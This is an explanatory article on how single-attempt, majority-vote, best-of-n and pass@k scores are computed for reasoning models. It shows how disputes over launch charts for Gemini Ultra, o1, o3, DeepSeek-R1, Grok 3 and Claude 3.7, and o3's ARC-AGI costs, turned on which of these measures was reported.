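# Single-attempt, majority-vote and best-of-n scores in the headline results of reasoning models

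## What single-attempt, majority-vote and best-of-n scores measure

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before answering. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, often in competition mathematics, graduate-level science or programming. When developers launch a model, they usually publish a chart or table with one number, the headline score, for each benchmark.

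A reasoning model's headline score depends heavily on how many tries the model gets. A tester can take one answer per question (single-attempt), or collect 64 answers and submit either the most common one (majority-vote) or the one a second model picks as most promising (best-of-n). The extra tries usually raise the score even though the model is the same, and they always take more compute. People disagree about which procedure should produce the headline score.

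### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can lead to different reasoning and a different final answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one, which ought to make the output repeatable. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that commercial services still give varying answers at that setting. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes from it, the main reason is that server load varies, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together.

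A model has some chance, from 0 to 100%, of answering a given question correctly. To grade a response, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, used algebra software for the comparison, so that 1/√3 and √3/3 counted as the same answer, and gave no marks for the working. Each score below turns the graded answers into a percentage in a different way.

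### The scores, and who picks the answer

**Pass@1**, the single-attempt score, is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the questions. Testers can estimate it from one answer per question. **Averaged pass@1** estimates the same quantity more precisely by running every question many times and taking the mean. Neither method selects among answers, so every wrong answer lowers the score.

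**Majority vote**, written cons@k or maj@k, takes k answers per question and submits the most common. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. With 40 samples per question, it raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The answer key is used only after the vote, to grade the winning answer. Despite the name, the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) states this rule and two details that most launch charts omit: it breaks ties at random and does not count responses with no readable answer. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, so it suits numbers or multiple-choice letters better than essays.

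In **best-of-n**, a selector picks one of n answers to submit without knowing the correct answer. The selector may be a reward model (a model trained to score answers), a verifier or another judge. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) also counts a majority vote as a selector, but people mostly use "best-of-n" when the selector scores each answer separately. Scoring has an advantage over voting because a good reward model can pick out a correct answer that only a few samples reached, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes.

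A poor selector can make things worse, though, and more candidates can make them worse still. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start from the fact that best-of-n succeeds only when the top-scoring correct answer beats the top-scoring wrong one. Suppose the selector's scores follow bell curves, with correct answers scoring higher on average (μc > μw) but wrong answers more widely spread (σw > σc). With few candidates the higher average tends to win. With many, the extreme scores decide, and those come from the wider curve. The turning point lies at roughly

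n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 1.5, that is only about 7 candidates.

**Pass@k** counts a question as solved if any of k answers is correct. Scoring it requires the true answer or, for a program, the tests it must pass. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe it as the best of k samples picked by an oracle. On 164 programming problems, their model solved 37.7% with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, picking the one to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability solved 44.5%, while picking one that passed the tests solved 77.5%. The last two figures use the same model and number of samples, so the 33-point difference comes entirely from using the tests to pick.

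Testers do not need a fresh batch of k answers for every estimate. They draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute for each question

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets that contain no correct answer, so the whole expression is the share that contain at least one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A tempting shortcut plugs the observed 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k and gets 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average, even though the same expression is exactly right when p is the true chance.

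**Pass^k** (read "pass hat k") counts a question as solved only if all k attempts are correct, whereas pass@k requires only one correct attempt. Its estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of correct attempts out of n. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, where handling a refund correctly three times out of four is not good enough. GPT-4o completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single try but only about 25% on all eight of eight tries. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the successes must have been concentrated in tasks that the model nearly always got right. Both estimators assume that one attempt does not affect the next, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly. If an agent edits a database, the database therefore has to be reset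 between tries.

At k = 1 the vote, pass@k and pass^k all reduce to pass@1. They come apart as k grows.

### Four questions, worked through

Suppose a model answers the four questions on a hypothetical benchmark correctly 60%, 40%, 30% and 5% of the time, respectively. On the first two, its wrong answers are spread over many values, none of them common. On the third, it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and on the fourth, it gives one 40% of the time.

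| Question | One answer is right | Most common wrong answer | Vote of 64 is right | Any of 64 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | rare | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 40% | rare | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | about 3% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 5% | 40% | almost 0% | 96% |
| **Score** | **pass@1: 34%** | | **cons@64: about 50%** | **pass@64: 99%** |

So the same model scores 34%, 50% or 99%, depending on the measure. Its best-of-64 score depends on the selector. A selector that picked at random would score 34%, a perfect one would score 99%, and one that preferred wrong answers would score below 34%. The model's pass^4 score would be about 4%.

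On the second question, the model is wrong more often than right, but the right answer is still its most common one, so a vote over 64 samples picks it almost every time. On the third question, voting lowers accuracy. A single sample has a 30% chance of being right, but in 64 samples the right answer appears about 19 times and the most common wrong one about 32 times, so the vote is nearly always wrong. More samples make this more certain, because a vote converges on the answer the model gives most often. This is also why voting levels off early while pass@k keeps climbing. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 samples already gave 97% of the accuracy that voting would ever reach on their harder mathematics set.

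Questions like the third are common, at least for small models on hard material. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. The overall scores still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because voting greatly raised the chance of a correct answer on a few questions.

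Neither of those models was a reasoning model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off, on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The probability rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model on one mathematics set. Matching wrong answers hurt majority voting, but reasoning also left fewer questions on which the model was mostly wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

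### Why one attempt should not mean one run

Pass@1 is a model's chance of answering correctly in one attempt, and a single run through a benchmark gives a noisy estimate of it. AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of its score on a single run is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 points, and two runs could easily come out at 73% and 87%. Averaging 64 runs divides the standard deviation by 8, to about 1 point.

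(Equal chances on every question are the noisiest case for a given average. A model that always solved 24 of the questions and never the other 6 would also average 80%, with no noise between runs at all.)

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this noise by running nine small reasoning models with 20 random seeds each (the numbers that start the random draws). They report standard deviations in pass@1 of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure looks more like a range than a standard deviation, because independent draws on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 cannot produce a standard deviation much above 9 points, and the largest in their own results table for that benchmark is 8.9. Even so, many of the improvements other researchers had claimed for small models fell within the run-to-run variation of the starting model. Hochlehnert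 and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on benchmarks this small, and DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, averages 64.

They also varied the test settings one at a time:

- Temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and top-p, which cuts off the least likely tokens, by up to 8.
- Running the same model on a different computing cluster moved its AIME score by up to 8 points.
- Swapping one evaluation program for another left one model unchanged at 26.6% and took another from 22.2% to 17.7%.
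- Leaving out the prompt format on which a model was trained lowered its score, as did a tight limit on the length of its responses.

More runs don't remove the effects of most settings, so a pass@1 score reported without its settings is hard to compare with others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores and recommends resampling answers instead. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, the steadier settings also gave lower scores.

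Noise of this size changes rankings. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 reasoning models 80 times each on four 30-question mathematics benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, the agreement between a ranking from one run and the 80-run ranking was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement, so roughly one pair of models in ten was in the wrong order. When samples are few, pass@k is a worse basis for ranking than the plain average, because its rankings take more runs to settle, as Hariri, Samandar and colleagues found in *Don’t Pass@𝑘*.

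Averaging over repeated runs does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. Sixty-four runs of AIME yield 1,920 answers to only 30 questions, and the model might do better or worse on another year's 30. Error bars that treat repeated answers to one question as independent are too narrow, and *evalci* (2026) notes that correct error bars can be more than three times as wide.

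### Longer reasoning and more attempts

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Serial compute goes into a longer chain of reasoning within one attempt, and parallel compute goes into more attempts. A single-attempt score fixes the number of attempts but not the length of the reasoning, so two models can both be scored on pass@1 when one wrote 2,000 tokens per question and the other 50,000.

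Serial computation, meaning longer reasoning within an attempt, matters a lot. Althoubi's experiment changed only the reasoning mode and kept the weights (the model's learned numbers) the same. With reasoning off, the models got fewer than four of eight attempts right on 37% of the problems, averaged over the five benchmarks and both model sizes. With reasoning on, that share fell to 14%. No vote or selector was involved, so the whole improvement would show up in pass@1.

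According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), techniques related to best-of-n are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra compute on each query. Users see only one reply, so a tester may record a single attempt when the service has picked that reply from several. To hold total compute fixed, a tester needs a budget, a limit on the tokens, money or time that the system may spend on each question, however it divides them.

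## How developers have reported and compared these scores

Complaints about launch scores often conflate two objections, that the developer used many attempts to get its score and that it compared this score with a rival's score obtained in a different way. Either can be true without the other. Comparing two majority votes over 64 attempts is fair, although each vote takes a lot of compute. A comparison of single attempts can still be unfair if one model reasoned for far longer. The most prominent disputes, over Gemini Ultra and Grok 3, were mostly about the comparison. With o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the problem was that customers could not buy the system that earned the top score.

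### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4, December 2023

Google announced Gemini Ultra with a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The MMLU paper had estimated human experts' score at 89.8%, so Google presented Ultra as the first model to reach that level. The previous best score was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4.

GPT-4 had earned its 86.4% "5-shot", meaning that the prompt contained five example questions with their answers. Google labelled Ultra's score CoT@32. CoT stands for chain of thought, or written-out reasoning, and the 32 counts the chains that the model sampled for each question, not examples in the prompt. Google's Gemini Team (2023), in *Gemini*, describe a vote with a fall-back:

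1. The model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer.
2. If agreement on the most common answer passes a set threshold, the model submits that answer.
3. Otherwise it ignores all 32 and submits its "greedy" answer, the one it gives with no written reasoning when it always takes the likeliest option.

The team tuned the threshold for each model on a separate validation set. Their thinking was that when a model's chains disagree badly, the reasoning may have done more harm than good. They also ran GPT-4 through the same procedure, which allows four comparisons of like with like:

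| Procedure on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains, no fall-back | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains with the fall-back | 90.0% | 87.3% |

A majority vote over 32 sampled chains scored only 1 point higher than a single greedy answer for Gemini Ultra. Falling back to the greedy answer when the chains disagreed added another 5 points, even though greedy answers were right only 84% of the time overall. The vote and the greedy answer must therefore have been wrong on different questions, and the level of agreement must have been a good guide to which one to trust. The fall-back did not raise GPT-4's score. With the majority vote alone, Ultra would have fallen well short of the human-expert mark. It passed that mark only with the fall-back rule, which Google's own team devised.

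The complaint about the comparison is stronger, because Ultra's lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.7 when both models are scored under Google's rule, and GPT-4 was ahead under the other three procedures. The Gemini Team published all of these numbers in a table and an appendix, but their main text compares Ultra's 90.04% with GPT-4's 86.4%. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected at the time that Google had kept the five-example scores out of prominent view. The same table has a similar mismatch in grade-school mathematics, where Ultra's 94.4% came from a vote of 32 and GPT-4's 92.0% is labelled as using fine-tuning and five examples, with no mention of a vote.

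Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded the same way the following week, before Ultra was on general sale. Its researchers ran GPT-4 with Medprompt+, an elaborate prompting method that grew out of work on medical questions and combines answers from two prompting strategies. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks*, this raised GPT-4's score to 90.10%, 0.06 points ahead of Ultra. GPT-4's scores on this one exam therefore ranged from 84.2% to 90.1%, a wider range than any gap between the two models.

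### OpenAI's o1 and o3, September and December 2024

OpenAI was more open about how many attempts were behind each score when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model. In the main chart of *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), solid bars show pass@1 and shaded extensions show the score from a majority vote among 64 samples. On AIME 2024, o1 scored 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with the majority vote, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. GPT-4o, the older model, averaged 12%.

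Readers of the caption could compare o1 with GPT-4o on equal terms, but the comparison with people was looser. OpenAI opened the post by placing o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME, without mentioning samples. Further down, it linked that ranking to a score of 13.9 out of 15, which is the 1,000-sample result. With one sample per problem, which is closer to a student handing in one set of answers, o1 averaged 11.1.

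When OpenAI announced o1's scores, it released only o1-preview, an earlier version that scored 44.6% on AIME with a single attempt and 56.7% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. A customer who asked o1-preview each AIME question once could expect less than half the 93% success rate reported for o1.

Majority voting helped much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0% and o1-preview's from 73.3% to 78.3%, so the weaker model scored slightly higher with voting. On the biology questions, voting lowered o1's score from 69.2% to 68.4%. A shaded extension on a bar can't show a loss, which is one reason to print both scores.

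OpenAI also entered a specially trained model derived from o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The rules allow 50 submissions per problem, so multiple attempts are part of the contest for humans too. The system generated a large pool of programs and selected 50 to submit, using the public test cases, tests it had written and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, against an average of 156 for 50 programs picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, far more than human contestants are allowed, and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line. That score is similar to pass@k because it relies on the contest's own grader to identify the best programs.

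OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, with a score of 96.7% on AIME 2024, but how it sampled the answers is not established. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* (2024) reported that o3 missed just one question. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Introduces o3* compared the score with 83.3% for o1 and 56.7% for o1-preview, which are the 64-vote scores from September. This comparison was fair if o3's score also came from a vote, but it understated the improvement if o3 had a single attempt.

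o3's December score of 96.7% equals 29 questions out of 30, which suggests a majority vote or a single run. A vote gives one final answer per question, so its score must equal a whole number of questions, as 83.3% (25) and 56.7% (17) do. An average over many runs seldom does, and o1's pass@1 of 74.4% does not. OpenAI (2025) did not explain the December figure in its launch post when it released o3 the following April.

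*OpenAI's o3* (2024), from the researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, attributes o3's rating of 2,727 on the programming contest site Codeforces to a vote over an undisclosed number of samples. The rating for o1 had been 1,673, and without the number of samples nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the rise came from a better model. Lambert also remarked that readers commonly missed what the shading in OpenAI's earlier charts meant. Customers could not check the results themselves when o3 was announced, because OpenAI had not said when they might get the model, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported that day.

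### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its sampling more fully in the paper introducing its reasoning model R1. It set temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.95, allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response, and estimated pass@1 on AIME by averaging the scores of 64 responses to each question. DeepSeek avoided greedy decoding because it caused repetitive output and unstable scores in long-reasoning models.

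DeepSeek-R1's headline score on AIME 2024 was an averaged pass@1 of 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. For R1-Zero, a sibling model trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek reported both a pass@1 of 71.0% and a score of 86.7% by majority vote over 64 samples. The September version of o1 had scored 74.4% and 83.3% on the same two measures. Reporting only the majority-vote scores would have hidden that R1-Zero trailed o1 on single attempts.

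Neither complaint is a strong objection to DeepSeek's reporting. DeepSeek kept majority-vote scores out of its main comparison and compared each score with one of the same kind. It also released the models' weights, so outsiders could rerun the tests. Reporting both the single-attempt average and the majority-vote score takes almost no extra computation, because the 64 responses sampled for a stable average can also be used for the vote.

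### Grok 3, February 2025

A month later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 and a smaller model, Grok 3 mini. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives Grok 3 a score of 93.3%, labeled cons@64, on AIME 2025, a competition held only days before. The next sentence gives unlabeled scores of 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on a coding benchmark. The newsletter Data Phoenix reported that xAI's announcement also included single-attempt scores for both models, and that the figure for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort came from MathArena, an outside evaluator that scores by pass@1.

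| AIME 2025 | Single attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |

The dispute was about o3-mini's missing majority-vote score. On single attempts (pass@1), o3-mini led both Grok models. Grok 3 led only when its majority-vote score was compared with o3-mini's single-attempt score, and even then the gap was about two questions out of 30. o3-mini's single-attempt score doesn't determine how it would have scored with voting, but voting raised Grok 3's score by 16 points on this contest and o1's by 9 on the previous year's. o3-mini needed a gain of about 7 points to match Grok 3's majority-vote score. The choice of measure also reverses the order of xAI's two models.

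Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, accused the Grok team of giving in to incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and wrote that o3-mini was better in every eval. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used." LatestLY (2025) reproduced both posts. Power's claim about every eval goes well beyond the AIME figures, but his objection to the comparison was better supported.

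Babuschkin also had a point. When OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini three weeks earlier, its mathematics chart also mixed single-attempt bars with shaded bars for majority votes over 64 attempts. But Data Phoenix noticed that the mismatch in OpenAI's chart put its new model at a disadvantage, whereas the one in xAI's chart favoured xAI's own model. OpenAI's chart showed o3-mini beating the older o1 even when only o1 had the benefit of voting. An uneven comparison can still support the conclusion that one model is better if that model wins despite the disadvantage.

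Subscribers to X's Premium+ plan got Grok 3's "Think" mode at launch, and access for software developers was due within weeks. xAI's post does not describe a setting that generates 64 answers and takes a majority vote, so a subscriber using Think mode should have expected a score nearer 77% than 93%.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the defence of voting

Five days after xAI's post, Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reported a best-of-n result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model scored 84.8% on GPQA, and 96.5% on its physics questions, using the equivalent compute of 256 independent samples, a learned scoring model to choose among the answers, and up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. Anthropic said in the same post that this kind of parallel sampling was not available in the released model.

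The accompanying graphs plot only Claude's results, showing the scoring model, a majority vote and pass@N as the number of samples grows. Results with the scoring model kept improving after those with the vote had levelled off. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) warned readers not to take the pass@N line for an evaluation result. The only remaining objections are to the number of attempts and to the fact that nobody could buy the result, since none of these comparisons involved unlike scores.

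Defenders of voting can argue that a system which samples many answers and picks one is still answering the question. Anthropic stressed that its selector worked without knowing the true answer. Customers can also run a simple vote themselves, since anyone with API access to a model can ask it the same multiple-choice question 64 times and take the most common answer. They would pay for 64 answers, but they could get the kind of result the score describes. That argument is weaker for Claude's 84.8%, which depended on a scoring model that Anthropic had not released.

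Reporting a score from several responses or agents is even easier to defend when the developer sells the whole system that produced it. OpenAI offered a stronger version of o1, called o1 pro, to subscribers paying $200 a month. Interconnects, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that o1 pro runs several responses in parallel and returns the most common answer. A voted score is therefore the relevant one for its customers, since a single-attempt score for plain o1 describes a different product. xAI did the same in July 2025 with Grok 4 Heavy, which has multiple AI agents work on a problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives 25.4% for Grok 4 alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% for Heavy. The separate name makes it hard to mistake the system's score for the single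 model's. The tools raised the score more than the extra agents did, by about 13 points compared with about 6.

The defence doesn't cover how the scores are compared. If a voted score describes a system, it is fair to compare it with a rival's system, or with the rival's model using the same voting method. Data Phoenix recounts that several people in the Grok argument went further and said no comparison was fair unless it accounted for the compute each side had used.

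### Launch tables after the Grok dispute

In its launch table for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google listed single-attempt scores, marked pass@1, and multiple-attempt scores in separate rows for AIME and GPQA. On AIME, Grok 3 scored 77.3% with a single attempt and 93.3% with multiple attempts. On GPQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.2% and 84.8%, respectively. Google gave only single-attempt scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and advertised that the model led without majority voting.

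In its post on o3 and o4-mini the next month, OpenAI named the measure beside each figure. On AIME 2025, with a Python interpreter, o4-mini scored 99.5% pass@1 and 100% by majority vote over 8 attempts, and o3 scored 98.4% and 100%. With single-attempt scores this close to 100%, voting makes little difference on this contest. OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models that had no tools. It also said that it ran all the models at high reasoning effort and averaged five runs on τ-bench, the customer-service test for agents.

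When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two scores, 72.5% and 79.4%, in the same table cell for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it got the higher score by running several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke existing tests, and using a scoring model to choose among the rest.

Labels like these resolve most of the complaint about comparing unlike scores, provided readers look at them. They show less about how much reasoning effort a model used. OpenAI sold o3-mini with low, medium and high effort settings, and ChatGPT used medium unless a paying user chose otherwise. Scores from all three settings can be true pass@1 scores, and "high" is the developer's own term, which doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens.

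## OpenAI's o3 results and the case for reporting cost

A reader can know how many attempts went into a score without knowing what they cost. This became hard to ignore in December 2024, when o3 set a record on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark by taking 1,024 samples per puzzle, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which one unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) explains that only an exact match counts. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o solved 5%.

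The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested o3 with two sample sizes that OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on 100 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize does not publish:

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens, all tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
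| Cost per task, latest prices | $26 | $4,560 |

Samples were equally long in both runs, so the larger run's extra 11.8 points seem to have come from taking more samples, not from longer reasoning. The larger run used 170 times as many tokens. At ARC Prize's latest prices, it cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more tasks, which is roughly $38,000 per extra task. Each doubling of the number of samples added about 1.6 points on average.

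ARC Prize did not say how o3 got from 1,024 samples to an answer. Its co-founder François Chollet speculated in the post that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, guided by a second model. A table ARC Prize published the next month lists the method only as "search + sampling". Interconnects inferred a majority vote, which would work here because two answer grids can match exactly, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

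The score was probably not pass@1024, though. The ARC-AGI leaderboard accepts two attempts and gives credit if either is right, a convention that *BDH-CQ* (2026) calls pass@2. If ARC Prize applied its usual rule, o3 had to narrow its samples to two grids without access to the correct answer.

### Breakthrough or brute force

ARC Prize called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" and denied that it came just from "applying brute force compute to the benchmark". It argued mainly that spending more on GPT-4 could not have produced these scores. In the same post it made efficiency "a required metric when reporting performance", using cost as a first approximation of efficiency, because systems now ran on such different budgets. It had paid people about $5 per task to do the same work.

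According to an earlier ARC Prize post about o1, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per task and testing them on the example grids. This complicates the argument, because heavy sampling had already raised an older model's score far above 5%. But o3 scored 33 points higher than Greenblatt's system with six samples, so ARC Prize's claim is well supported for the 75.7% result. It is much weaker for the rise to 87.5%, where the only known change was the number of samples.

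Training on the benchmark may also have improved o3's score. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. ARC Prize had no version without this training to test, so it could not say how much of the improvement came from it.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord objected to the charts on which OpenAI and ARC Prize had plotted score against cost. The cost axis was logarithmic, so a straight line looks like steady progress even though each further gain of, say, ten points multiplies the cost by the same factor. Ord described this pattern as characteristic of brute force, while accepting that refined methods sometimes show it too.

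Ord also pointed out that the chart never compared o1 and o3 at the same cost. The figures in ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) support this. At its highest setting, o1 scored 35% for $1.31 per task, while the cheapest o3 result was 75.7% for $20. Without results at the same cost, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the difference came from a better model.

The larger o3 run cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. If costs fell about fourfold a year, a thousandfold reduction would take five years, so Ord saw the score as a preview of what would be affordable around 2030.

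This turned out to be far too slow. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same benchmark for $11.64 per task, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 84.7% for $0.17. The survey suggests that the 390-fold drop in cost from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro came from less parallel sampling rather than better algorithms. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 scored only 75.7% when it took fewer samples.

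### Three prices for the same tokens

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so ARC Prize borrowed the prices of other models. It has revised its estimate twice:

| Estimate | Price borrowed from | Per million tokens | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
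| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The first two prices can be checked against the bill for the six-sample run on 400 public tasks, which used 111 million tokens. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted ARC Prize's original figure of $6,677, or $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize's table now gives $66,772 for the same tokens, or about $600 per million, because that row still uses the March price. This matches OpenAI's $600 price for o1-pro, which Willison (2025) noted was 15 times that of the released o3, then $40 per million output tokens.

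Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop defended the March revision by saying that o1-pro was closer to o3 in its use of test-time compute. But if o1-pro's price already covers several parallel responses per query, applying it to a count that includes every sample charges for the parallel work twice. The same may be true of o3-pro's price.

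These revisions affect whether o3 met the limit on ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which was $10,000 for 500 tasks. The six-sample run used about 145 million tokens on 500 tasks. That cost about $8,700 at the first price, so the run qualified for first place. It would have cost $87,000 at the March price and about $11,600 at the latest one, both over the limit. The cost of each extra task solved by the larger run rose from $29,000 to $288,000 and then fell to $38,000, although o3's answers and token counts stayed the same.

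In June 2025, OpenAI also cut the price of the released o3 from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, for what Willison described as "the very same model". At $8, the 1,024-sample run would cost $456 per task.

Failed requests can also raise costs. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a system built on GPT-5.2 cost $38.99 per task in ARC Prize's official run and $19.69 in the developers' own run on public tasks. Retries after API errors probably explain the difference, since 84% of the calls failed even in the cheaper run.

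### Lower scores for the released o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested earlier. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 returned only 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize marked the missing seven wrong. If all seven had been correct, the score would still have been only 60%. At high effort, o3 answered 37 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard because too many answers were missing, and warned that the 82% was probably inflated because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first.

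Something similar happened on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI developed with OpenAI's funding. In December, OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that o3 solved over 25% of them "in aggressive test-time compute settings", when no other model exceeded 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, as BusinessGhana reported, but most of the attention went to the 25%.

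It would be a mistake to treat either drop as the effect of taking fewer samples, because several other things had changed:

- OpenAI had changed the model itself, adding image input and tuning it for chat and other products.
- Every compute setting on sale was smaller than the one ARC Prize had tested.
- The December model had trained directly on ARC-AGI tasks. According to OpenAI, the released one had not.
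- On FrontierMath, OpenAI may have used 180 problems where Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI might also have had a better scaffold, meaning the software that lets a model run code and manage its work.

A pass@1 label wouldn't have explained the gap between o3's scores. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt with a Python tool. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that Epoch AI got 11% from the same model at the same effort with its own scaffold. That gap is even larger than the one for o3, although OpenAI had stated the number of attempts for o3-mini.

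Under the current rules of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits one answer per problem and can use at most a million tokens to find it. Epoch AI raised the limit from 100,000 tokens in November 2025 because models kept running out. It has since corrected errors in 42% of the problems, which raised scores for all models, so the 2025 percentages are not comparable with recent ones.

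### Retrying as a rival method

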